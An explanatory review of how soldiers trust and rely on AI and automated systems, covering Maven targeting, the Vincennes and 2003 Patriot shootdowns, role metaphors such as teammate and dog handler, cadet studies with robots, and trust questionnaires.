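# How soldiers trust, rely on and learn to decide with AI systems: the psychological concepts and the theory still needed

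## What soldiers decide with AI, and the basic ideas of trust and reliance

In the 1980s, American forces already had air-defence systems that could pick out a target and fire on it without further human action. Psychologists have long studied the people who supervise such equipment, along with pilots and industrial operators. These people must decide whether to act on a machine's output, often without being able to check it fully. Artificial intelligence (AI), here meaning software that learns from large amounts of data to recognise, predict, recommend or write, has brought the same problem to intelligence analysis, planning, supply and office work. Psychologists study how people make this choice, how often they get it right, and what training or design would help.

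### The machines, and what they leave to the soldier

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers a person a recommendation, which the person may accept or reject. The best-known military example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how users plan and order a strike with it. Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts check the labels. A user then selects a target, and the software ranks the available aircraft or other weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

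So a person still decides whether the box is labelled correctly, whether to attack, and with what. The software determines, less visibly, which objects get a box and which option is listed first.

Maven makes targeting much faster. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war, and CSIS credits the system with helping American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS also says that targeting can be this fast without becoming less rigorous. That may be true, but these figures measure output and staffing, not how often targets were mistaken. By September 2026 every US combatant command was using Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), and the department was extending it to supply, readiness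 and budgets.

With robots and drones, soldiers often make their decision earlier. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area, looks for a target and destroys itself in the attack. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists the Harpy class of these weapons among systems that can select and engage targets under set conditions. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes newer target-recognition software that lets operators define the permitted targets and the "kill box", the area in which the weapon may strike. An operator who has set these limits may never see a recommendation to accept or reject, and instead has to predict before launch what the weapon will encounter and how it will behave.

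Language models, which produce text in response to written requests, have reached far more people than either. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. It is intended for three million users, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. When soldiers use such a model as an assistant, to summarise a report or draft an order, they decide whether the text is true and fit to use.

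When an AI system works as an agent, carrying out a series of steps by itself, the soldier has to decide how much to let it do alone. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the command's personnel were watching agents perform routine tasks while a governance board decided which tasks agents could do unsupervised. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said an agent had taken two days to do work that took an analytics support officer six months. Probably no one could check all of that work and still keep the time saved, so the command has to rely on the board's decisions for much of the assurance that checking used to provide.

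### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is what psychologists call a construct, a property that they cannot observe directly. They infer it from what people say, what they do, or bodily signals such as heart rate. Any of these indicators can mislead. For example, a corporal may praise a system only because the officer who bought it is in the room.

Trust here means the attitude of expecting another agent to help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one is vulnerable. Theories differ on what trust consists of, and the section on measurement covers these differences. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a machine's output or leaving a task to it, regardless of how one feels about the machine.

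Soldiers can easily rely on a system they do not trust. For example, an air-defence operator might think poorly of her software because she has seen it make mistakes. When it shows an incoming missile, she has a minute to decide, the radio link to headquarters is down, and no other sensor covers that piece of sky, so she accepts its recommendation to fire. An observer who measured trust only by counting accepted recommendations would wrongly conclude that she trusted the software completely.

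Orders can also separate trust from reliance. Pilots of the F/A-18, a US Navy fighter, must keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle of climb better than a person can. Kahn quotes the flight manual's instruction to stay out of the loop and monitor the launch closely. Pilots therefore rely on the computer equally during the launch, whatever they think of it.

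Telling soldiers honestly about a machine's failures might help if they follow its bad advice because they trust it too much. If they follow it because they have no time or no alternative, knowing about the failures will lower their trust without changing how much they rely on the machine.

Calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how reliable it is. If a system is right nine times in ten and its operator expects that, her trust is well calibrated. But knowing the error rate does not tell her which recommendations are wrong. Suppose the system gives 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong. If she accepts them all, she follows ten bad ones. If she rejects ten at random to match the error rate, she will on average reject one bad recommendation and nine good ones. She needs appropriate reliance, which means following the system's advice when it is right and rejecting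 it when it is wrong. To do that, she needs some sign of whether each recommendation is right.

People can rely on a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on it too much, and *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides it into the usual two types of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong output, as when an analyst approves a strike on a lorry that the software has labelled a missile launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, the analyst might miss a real launcher because the software drew no yellow box around it. Errors of omission are harder to find afterwards because they leave no accepted recommendation in the log.

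Algorithm aversion is the rejection of machine advice that is as good as or better than the alternative. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, point out that it is only partly the opposite of automation bias. A person who over-relies on a system is not averse to it, but a person free of automation bias may be using the system well rather than rejecting its advice.

An older vocabulary covers more of the ground. Parasuraman and Riley, writing in 1997, distinguished four things people do with automation:

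- **Use** is the voluntary switching on or off of automation by its operator.
- **Misuse** is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions.
- **Disuse** is neglect or under-use, commonly after too many false alarms.
- **Abuse** is the automation of tasks by designers, and its introduction by managers, without due regard for what it does to human performance.

The last term, abuse, is the most valuable because it moves attention from the operator to the people who decided what the operator's job would be. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote misuse and disuse. Their definition of use fits armed forces less well because it assumes a voluntary choice, which the pilot on the catapult does not have.

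### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and can guide missiles to them. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports a more complicated account than the one writers on automation often give, in which people overruled a machine that was right.

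The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. Early on, an operator picked up an identification code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was not sending this code. The operator had left his equipment pointed at the airfield, so the signal may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. He announced an F-14, and a colleague put that label on the ship's large display. One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

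Aegis's recorded data show the aircraft climbing steadily, reaching nearly 13,000 feet by the time the first missile was fired. In the last minute or so, a petty officer reported, more and more loudly, that it was descending towards the ship. The senior air-defence officer beside the captain passed this on as fact, though a glance at the console in front of him would have shown that it was climbing. He told the inquiry that he knew these men were reliable and "had no reason to doubt them". The captain, busy with the gunboats, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

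A psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's medical service suggested that the petty officer, once convinced he was watching an attack, may have unconsciously distorted the incoming data to fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment." The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's information. The captain's superiors disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought it may have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have decided the matter, given the other signs of an attack.

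The CSET study overstates what Aegis did when it says that the system identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew did not recognise this. Kahn and colleagues repeat the claim in their 2026 paper as an instance of algorithm aversion. Crowe wrote that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify an aircraft's type, which people still had to judge. The crew did have correct altitude data, but the large screens could not display altitude in real time.

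Key people did not look at the machine's recommendation and relied on one another instead. There is no record of anyone seeing a recommendation and rejecting it, so the case is closer to disuse, in the sense of neglect, than to aversion. However, the mistake began with over-reliance on a different instrument, whose reading the same watch team believed too readily.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

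The opposite error is easier to document. Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has modes of operation much like those of Aegis. But Kahn and colleagues show in the CSET study that the Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track, while Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Patriot crew in Kuwait saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They queried it electronically for a friendly identification code, got no reply and fired. They destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both of its crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The Patriot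 crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed. But the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

This was an error of commission, but better-calibrated operators might have made it too. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault its crew did not know about. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had limited information about the airspace.

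A second Patriot unit later shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that phase of the war, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported figures that help explain why trusting the system was such poor advice. The largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were only nine enemy missiles among some 41,000 coalition sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. When enemy missiles are this rare, most alarms can be false even if the error rate is low. Suppose, for illustration, that software recognised every real missile and mistook only one friendly sortie in a thousand for a missile.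 It would raise 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so about four out of five alarms would be for friendly aircraft.

Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, applied Parasuraman and Riley's terms to the whole history of Patriot. Operational tests had already shown that the system could misclassify aircraft, but developers did not fully fix the fault and operator training did not cover it. Hawley calls this "undisciplined automation", which is what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse, and argues that it created the conditions for misuse by the crews. He warns against putting much blame on the operators, since they did what the Army had taught them. "Bias" may not be the right word for a belief that an organisation instils on purpose while its own test reports contain evidence against it.

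Giving a person control over firing did not fully solve the problem. According to the trade publication Breaking Defense, the F/A-18 was shot down after the Army had introduced new measures to ensure firm human control. *Machine Failing* (2024) offers a rival explanation based on how armed forces buy and develop software. In an earlier Patriot failure, specialists knew that the computer lost tracking precision when it ran for long periods. They had written a correction but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the system that long without a restart. The British investigation criticised both the classification criteria and the training, so its findings are consistent with both explanations. Better training would have improved the operators' chances of catching the error, and tighter criteria might have prevented it.

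### What is particular to military decisions

Much of the evidence on trust in machines comes from civilians, and several features of military work limit how far it carries over.

Rank affects how soldiers trust and rely on AI. Commanders seldom see a machine's output directly. Subordinates report it to them, as they did on the USS Vincennes. Admiral Crowe considered the captain's reliance on his team an absolute necessity, because nobody can recheck every reading in a fight. A commander's trust in the machine is therefore mixed with trust in the people who read it, and an order may override both.

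People can die whether a soldier acts on an alarm or rejects it. A year before the Vincennes fired, an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS Stark, and the inquiry lists that attack among the things on the captain's mind. A soldier therefore can't treat rejecting an alarm as the cautious option, as a doctor who can order another test might. With only one minute to decide, or even four, a soldier who wants to check the machine may have to rely on it or guess.

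Soldiers also face an enemy who wants the system to fail. Crowe's review of the Vincennes inquiry notes that an attacker could send a civilian identification code, or none, and might prefer to fly in a commercial air corridor if that caused confusion. Reliability figures from earlier tests don't account for new ways of fooling the system, so trust that was well calibrated in training can fail to match the system's actual reliability on the first day of a war.

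Soldiers also get little feedback to help them correct their trust in a system. A weather forecaster learns every morning whether yesterday's forecast was right, but Patriot crews faced only nine missiles in 30 days of war. According to Hawley, the system's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had also strengthened the habit of trusting it without question. Early feedback can be wrong, too. The crew of the Vincennes first reported that they had shot down an F-14, when they had shot down an airliner. Even when an error is obvious at once, its cause may not be. American forces shot down one of their own F-16s near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Two days later, with its investigation still under way, Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*).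 That account does not mention automation, and other crews cannot yet learn from it whether a person or a machine made the mistake.

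## Choosing the machine's role: tool, subordinate, trained animal or teammate

A unit that receives a robot or AI software also gives it a role, often without discussing it. Soldiers may store the machine with the other equipment, give it tasks and wait for a report, or keep a hand on the controls because they think it might do something unexpected. Writers on military AI mostly compare the machine with a tool, a subordinate, a trained animal or a teammate. Each comparison implies expectations about how the machine will behave and who may overrule whom. If those expectations are wrong, soldiers will rely on the machine in the wrong situations.

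### What each role leads a soldier to expect

A soldier expects a tool to do the same thing whenever she uses it in the same way. She decides when to use it and answers for the result. A rifle sight fits this description, but software that classifies aircraft fits it badly because its output depends on conditions the operator may not be able to see. The Patriot crew that destroyed the Tornado in 2003 had been taught to trust a missile symbol much as they would a gauge. When a unit treats such a system as a tool, its soldiers learn which buttons to press but may never learn where the system goes wrong.

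A unit has to decide for each task whether the human or the machine may overrule the other, because calling the machine a tool or a teammate does not determine which has authority. The F/A-18's flight computer, for example, is a piece of equipment, yet pilots must leave the controls to it during a catapult launch.

A subordinate receives a goal and works out the steps. Cyber Command's software agents already work roughly like this. A commander can overrule a subordinate at any time, but a human subordinate also has a duty to query an order that makes no sense and to refuse one that is plainly unlawful. Suppose a captain tells a sergeant to watch a road for enemy vehicles, and a column of refugees comes down it. The sergeant will report the refugees, although nobody asked about them. A drone programmed to report military vehicles may send nothing, and the captain may conclude that the road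 is empty. A captain who thinks of the drone as a sergeant is more likely to make this error of omission.

A handler expects a working animal to perform a practised task reliably most of the time and occasionally do something else. The handler decides when to let it off the leash and when to call it back. The animal has no authority, but it can ignore a command. Treating a machine as a trained animal goes wrong when the handler relies on intuition about how the machine will behave that experience has not justified.

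Soldiers expect a teammate to catch their mistakes, volunteer information and adjust when the plan changes. Authority can also shift among human teammates. On an American firing range, even the most junior soldier may call a ceasefire, and a machine with the same standing could stop a person from firing. Army leaders have been more cautious about giving machines authority. General James Rainey of Army Futures Command told soldiers that ethical decisions in combat would stay with people, according to Army Times' *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* (2023). "We're never going to offload that on a robot," Rainey said. A soldier who wrongly sees the machine as a teammate may wait for a warning that its software cannot give, or take a risk to save the machine.

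### The case for the teammate

Army researchers have argued for treating the machine as a teammate. In the Army Research Laboratory's *Researchers better understand human-machine relationships* (2021), the kinesiologist Jason Metcalfe objects to the habit of asking whether a human or an AI will do a job. His group holds that people and machines fail in different ways, so each can cover for the other.

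To show when this should happen, the group drew up a "landscape of human-AI partnership" with three axes: the time available to respond, the certainty of the information and the complexity of the problem. Simple problems have well-defined solutions that are easy to identify, while complex ones have ambiguous requirements that neither people nor AI can handle robustly alone. Brandon Perelman, a psychologist in the group, thinks a machine can do the work much faster than a person when the problem is fairly simple, especially when time is short or information is uncertain. Partnership matters more as complexity rises. Designers can plot the regions a technology covers to find where soldiers will have to support it.

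Complexity is the hardest of the three to judge beforehand. Missile defence can look simple, because an object either is a missile or is not. Since there is also very little time, the landscape would then favour the machine. In Iraq, the many friendly aircraft made the problem more complex than it looked. Someone who misjudged that complexity would have given the job to the wrong party, whether or not they used the landscape.

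Perelman's example of partnership is centaur chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. The example is weaker than it once was because chess programs have become so strong that a human partner now adds little. A partnership based on complementary abilities lasts only while each partner does something better than the other.

In *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, the RAND analyst Ryseff (2024) applies the argument to how models are trained. Developers are tempted to train a model on the easiest cases, which soldiers may already handle well. Ryseff's example is a model that detects roadside bombs. Suppose, using numbers invented here for illustration, that soldiers find 70 out of 100 bombs. One model finds 80, but soldiers would have found 68 of those anyway, so it adds 12. Another finds only 25, but soldiers would have missed all of them, so it adds 25. The second model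 looks far worse when tested alone but is about twice as useful to the unit, provided that soldiers act on its detections. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) makes a related argument about command, that armed forces should consider a model's "cognitive fit" with the people who use it as well as its reliability.

Ryseff still wants people to be the dominant partner, because war depends on context and unwritten knowledge that no dataset fully captures. That reason may weaken as software becomes more capable, but Rainey's promise to keep ethical decisions for people need not depend on what machines can do.

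All of this supports designing and testing people and machines together, but it gives soldiers much less reason to regard the machine as a comrade. Soldiers depend on one another partly because each can be hurt and punished, and software can't be. A sentry who falls asleep, for example, endangers herself and may face a court martial.

The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman found that the words people use about trust fall into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two make up performance trust and the last two moral trust. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, the philosopher Wood (2026) argues that testing could show a military system to be reliable and capable even if nobody understands how it works. A system that always held back when civilians were near might also count as ethical, in a loose sense. But Wood finds it unclear how an AI could be sincere.

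A defender of the teammate model can reply that a gun crew needs coordination more than sincerity, which seems right for gunnery. But soldiers also trust their comrades not to abandon them, and a machine's good test record can't replace that trust.

### Humans as handlers

Wood proposes that soldiers who work with opaque AI should see themselves as handlers, like the handlers of combat assault dogs. A system is opaque when people cannot readily follow how it gets from its inputs to its outputs. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasoning either, but handlers can work with the dog because they have trained with it and learned which situations are likely to make it misbehave.

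Under the proposal, handlers would be present while developers train the system, learn what data is used to train it, and try to trick or break it. In the field, an officer could order a task, but the handler would judge whether the system could do it lawfully there and would have to halt a strike if it could not. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians diagnose any faults and have a say in retraining. Wood also expects this arrangement to make clear who is accountable for the outcome.

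The power to halt a strike is probably the most useful part, because the same person then has both the authority and the knowledge, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had only the authority.

Wood prefers the dog handler to two other comparisons. Some writers have likened autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Wood thinks the moral and legal wrong of using children in war taints the discussion, and that frightened children are a poor baseline for how unpredictable a weapon should be. Others compare human-machine teams to centaurs, as in chess. Wood accepts that this has helped people think about such teams, but objects that a centaur fuses the human and the machine into one body. A drone that picks out a target while its operator is looking elsewhere is acting without the operator's direct control, and dog handlers take for granted that their animals may act that way.

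The comparison with a trained animal holds best for a robot or drone that stays with the same few people. Wood points out that a hunting retriever and a guide dog will both fetch an object on command, but the retriever runs straight for it, while the guide dog first makes sure its owner is safe. Two machines with identical hardware can differ in the same way because of how developers trained them. Someone who has worked with both machines would know the difference, even if a specification sheet doesn't show it.

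The comparison with dogs fails in several ways, some of which Wood lists. A fault in networked software can appear on many weapons at once, whereas a frightened dog makes one mistake in one place. Dogs fail through fear or frenzy, and AI systems fail because of programming errors, bad training data or enemy jamming, so a handler has to look for different warning signs. Another practical difference is that a software update can change a system's behaviour overnight, after which last month's experience may mislead. A language model can also produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one, while a dog shows unease in its ears and posture.

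The handler analogy is also hard to apply to large numbers of users. Wood argues that a force cannot simply buy an AI system and expect to use it fully responsibly and effectively, any more than a person can buy a trained dog and expect it to obey. But the millions of intended users of GenAI.mil cannot all be present while Google or OpenAI trains a model. The analogy may suit the crew of an armed robot, but it offers little to a clerk who asks a chatbot to summarise a report, beyond the advice to learn the model's habits.

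The main question is whether familiarity makes people better at predicting failure or only more trusting. Wood says that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. This suggests that familiarity increases trust, but soldiers need their trust to match the system's reliability. Wood concedes in a footnote that trust based on familiarity may not lead directly to accurate prediction, and that some technical knowledge is also necessary. Wood also wants handlers to rely on well-honed "gut feelings" when there is no time to check. Good instincts usually depend on frequent feedback, which a dog handler gets every day but a missile-defence crew seldom gets.

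Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment that asks soldiers who had helped train a system, and others who had only read its test results, to predict where it would fail next. Wood presents the proposal as a sketch and leaves such work to others.

Wood also treats the handler as only a starting point, and ends by asking soldiers to view AI systems as collaborators whether or not the systems are really agents. That is a lot to ask, because a soldier would have to treat the machine as a partner, remember that it is not one, and be ready to lose it.

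### Attachment to machines

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities, such as intentions or feelings, to something nonhuman. Attachment is an emotional bond that makes a person value one particular robot beyond its usefulness. A person can anthropomorphize a robot without being attached to it, for example by joking that it is stubborn but not caring whether it is destroyed.

The best-known stories concern bomb-disposal robots. Wood repeats two from a 2009 news report. In one, a soldier with tears in his eyes asked a repair shop whether it could put "Scooby-Doo" back together. In the other, a soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a disabled robot. The first is fairly clear evidence of attachment. The second soldier may have been attached too, but may also have known that without the robot a person would have to walk up to the next bomb.

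Julie Carpenter studied this more systematically, interviewing 23 American bomb-disposal personnel for research published in 2013. They described frustration, anger and sometimes sadness at losing a robot, but said these feelings did not affect their work. Interviews are good evidence that such feelings exist but weaker evidence of how they affect behaviour, since few professionals would tell an interviewer that affection for a machine had impaired their judgement.

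Soldiers' attachment to robots matters because the Army plans human-machine platoons in which "machines, not soldiers, make first contact with the enemy", as an officer put it in Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years*. A unit that would go back for a wounded human scout should be willing to leave a disabled robot behind. Wood suggests bonding the handler with the software and loading it into whichever vehicle is available, so that losing the vehicle does not mean losing the partner. It is unknown whether people can become attached to the software without also becoming attached to the vehicle.

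Researchers cannot measure soldiers' attachment to robots simply by replacing "friend" with "robot" in a questionnaire about attachment between people. When a soldier reports distress at losing a comrade, the cause is usually clear, but distress at losing a robot may come from grief or from fear of having to do the robot's job. Researchers could separate the two by asking how the soldier would feel if an identical replacement arrived within the hour, because a replacement should remove most of the fear but not the grief.

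### Team measures when one member is a machine

Perceived teammate-likeness is the degree to which a person sees a machine as a teammate instead of a tool. Researchers devised the construct for machines, so it avoids borrowing a scale from human teams. Its weakness is that people can mean different things by "teammate". One soldier may rate a robot highly because it does a full share of the work, but might still abandon it under fire without hesitation. Another may give it a high rating because it seems to care about the squad.

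Psychologists often measure a shared mental model by asking each team member separately how the parts of a task fit together and then comparing the answers. A machine can't answer in the same sense. A language model can produce text about the task, but that text may not match how the system behaves. Researchers can still usefully measure how well a soldier predicts the machine's behaviour, though this covers only the soldier's half of the shared model. Ryseff recommends repeated practice under realistic conditions to build this ability to predict.

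Sharing a display is not enough either. On the USS Vincennes, the whole watch team could see the same incorrect label on the large screen.

Team cohesion is the extent to which members relate to one another as a group and hold together. *One Team, One Fight*, a July 2025 RAND report by Wong, Hou and colleagues, examines the difficulties the Army may meet when it pairs soldiers with AI. Its abstract describes cohesion in the best small units, where one soldier instantly recognises another's silhouette and gait in the dark. Soldiers could learn a robot's gait, but every robot of that model may walk the same way, so they would recognise the model and not the individual robot. Questions about human cohesion also assume that members can return a bond, which a robot could not do.

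Collective efficacy is a team's shared belief that it can do its task. As far as anyone knows, software has no such belief, so researchers can measure only the human members' confidence in the humans and machine together. It may be hard to tell how much of this is confidence in the machine.

### The Wingman study

These difficulties all appear in the Army's Wingman study. Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020, *Human–Autonomy Teaming*) recruited 28 West Point cadets to work in pairs in a simulator that ran the software of a real armed robotic vehicle. One cadet drove the robot and the other operated its weapon, and they could use a gamepad or switch on autonomous functions. Ralph Brewer, a retired master sergeant, told the U.S. Army press office that he played the vehicle commander.

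The cadets had five minutes of training, then practice and two exercises with five target engagements each. The whole session lasted 55 minutes, whereas crews of ordinary vehicles have six months to train before they qualify. Targets stayed visible for 100 seconds in the first exercise and 50 in the second. The 12 pairs with complete data averaged about 61 points out of 100 in the first exercise and 65 in the second, below the 70 points an engagement needed to qualify. The difference between the exercises was not statistically significant. Because the shorter time limit always came second, practice may have cancelled out its effect.

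Schaefer and colleagues wrote that no validated scale of cohesion existed for teams of people and autonomous machines. They used their own questionnaire, with seven-point ratings of readiness, confidence and trust, and took positive correlations among the answers as a sign of cohesion. But the published correlations are between different answers from cadets in the same role. They show that a gunner who gave a high rating on one question tended to give high ratings on others. To show cohesion, the researchers needed at least to compare each gunner's answers with those of the driver in the same crew. They found no significant difference between drivers and gunners on average, but with so few pairs this is weak evidence of agreement.

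The same correlations are more informative about what cadets meant by "team". Confidence in oneself and confidence in the team to operate the vehicle correlated at 0.86 among gunners (1 would be a perfect correlation) and at almost the same level among drivers. The cadets apparently made little distinction between the two. But among drivers, trust in the weapon's autonomy correlated with confidence in the team at only 0.20, which was not statistically significant. The questionnaire did not specify whether "the team" included the robot, and cadets may have been thinking mainly of the people when they rated it.

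Confidence in the team's ability to operate the robotic vehicle also grew quickly, with ratings rising by about 0.9 points between practice and the first exercise and by another half a point in the second. Cadets fired sooner in the second exercise. Some of that speed may reflect skill, but targets disappeared after 50 seconds, which also ruled out the slowest shots. Scores barely changed, so the study does not firmly establish that the extra confidence was well calibrated.

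In *Identifying New Team Trust and Team Cohesion Metrics*, a shorter paper on the same experiment, Milner, Seong and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion. They write that cadets tended to trust the autonomy more than their human teammates, and that a robotic vehicle can therefore be viewed as a teammate. However, they published no test of that comparison. The claim also fits poorly with Schaefer and colleagues' figures, in which trust in the weapon's autonomy averaged about 4.5 out of 7, while the other ratings of the two autonomous systems fell between 5.3 and 5.8. Even if the cadets did trust the robot more, that would not make it a teammate, since people may trust a good calculator more than a colleague's arithmetic.

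In a later paper, *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues describe using team-trust measures in live-fire exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Using the measures in the field answers the complaint that a simulator is too artificial, but it does not establish what the ratings mean.

### A robot dog at West Point

During summer field training, researchers gave platoons from a much larger group of cadets a four-legged robot called Spot. Cadets could use it or ignore it, the researchers write in their account for West Point's Modern War Institute. *Psychologists on a Mission* (2026), in the journal *Ergonomics in Design*, probably covers the same work, since it describes psychologists' field research on future Army leaders and robot teammates in large, realistic exercises.

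The study had 357 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 21. About three-quarters had never used a robot in military training. The participants reported extremely high trust in their fellow cadets and strong team cohesion. They tended to see robots more as tools than as teammates.

Cadets gave Spot orders in ordinary speech, such as to crouch behind a tree, and a researcher steered it by remote control as though it were responding by itself. Psychologists call this a Wizard of Oz design. It kept software failures from spoiling the comparison between platoons. Some cadets said that Spot had become "almost like another person", which was partly true because a person was interpreting their orders.

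On the raid, a quick assault on a group of buildings, some platoons abandoned the robot and others kept it as a backup. Many eventually sent it ahead to scout, climb stairs and check rooms. Their opinion of it improved, and the researchers describe a slow change from tool to teammate. But platoons chose whether to use Spot, so the warmest comments may come from cadets who were more inclined to like it. One cadet praised it for preventing a casualty by passing through an area with a tripwire mine, which is at least as much a reason to value an expendable tool as a teammate.

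Other cadets had to attack an enemy vehicle after a long walk through thick undergrowth. Spot was noisy, slow and poor on rough ground, and they gave up on it. One cadet had expected to follow the robot, but it could not keep pace. Another compared it to "a skittish dog" and wished for a Rottweiler.

Both groups had the same robot, so much of the difference probably came from the task. A commander who decides a machine's role when it is delivered may have to reconsider it for each mission. The cadets had little basis for deciding Spot's role. The researchers had only a couple of minutes to explain what it could do, and on the raid most cadets did not trust it enough to use it until near the end. Wood's handlers would have met the robot while its developers were still training it.

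## Measuring trust and judging whether reliance is justified

A commander who suspects that her platoon trusts its robot too much could give the soldiers a questionnaire, observe their behavior or monitor their heart rates, but these methods might give different results. Even with a perfect measure of trust, she could not tell whether the soldiers trusted the robot too much, because high trust is a mistake only if the robot does not deserve it. She also needs to know how often the robot is right, how often her soldiers are right without it, and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

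### What trust rests on

In 1995 the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman argued that people decide whether to trust someone by judging that person's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill at the task, benevolence is goodwill towards the person deciding whether to trust, and integrity is keeping to principles that person accepts. A private might think a lieutenant is skilled and honest but doubt that he cares whether the platoon gets home safely.

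John Lee and Katrina See adapted the scheme to automation in 2004. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) explain in *To Trust or Distrust AI* that, in Lee and See's version, people judge performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its makers developed it). These correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence, respectively. Soldiers can learn about performance by using a system, but for process and purpose they mostly have to rely on what an instructor or the manufacturer tells them, so part of their trust in the system is trust in those people.

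Benevolence is the hardest idea to apply to machines, because people don't think of a radar as wishing its operator well. One solution is to look for goodwill in the people who built the machine. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine an AI assistant that recommended phone contracts. Some read that it had listed the best contracts first, and others that it had put sponsors' contracts first without disclosing this. Average trust was 5.1 out of 7 in the first group and 2.8 in the second. McGrath and colleagues call this a difference in integrity, but the participants may equally have been reacting to whose interests the assistant served.

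Military software might rank weapons by time to strike because someone chose speed as its goal. An officer who cares more about sparing a nearby clinic would have reason to distrust the ranking, even if every figure in it is correct. Benevolence here could mean that the software works toward the goals its user would want. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that shared values, as well as perceived competence, can foster trust between people. It examines how people choose among AI advisers whose decisions and reasoning match their own to different degrees. For a weapon, it seems safer to ask what goal the developers gave the software, and whether an enemy could have tampered with it, than to ask whether the software cares.

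In a 2015 review, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir sorted trust by its source. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload, danger and the operator's mood. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system from its reputation or from using it. Two soldiers who give a system the same trust rating may therefore need different treatment, because one may trust all machines while the other has watched this one work for a month.

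Dispositional trust in machines appears to be more than general trustfulness. McGrath and colleagues found that a tendency to trust other people had little consistent relation to trust in an AI system. A tendency to trust machines was more closely related to it, but in their first study this was mainly true when the system worked well. The correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 among people who read about a successful system and from -0.09 to 0.15 among those who read about a failing one. The difference was smaller in a second study, which varied the system's fairness. If the first study's pattern holds for soldiers, screening recruits for trust in machines would do little to predict how they will react once a machine starts making mistakes.

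### Questionnaires

According to the reference guide *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, the most widely used questionnaire is the one Jian and colleagues published in 2000. People rate its 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive", and the other seven positive, such as "The system is dependable". Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so researchers commonly reverse the scores on the negative statements and average all 12.

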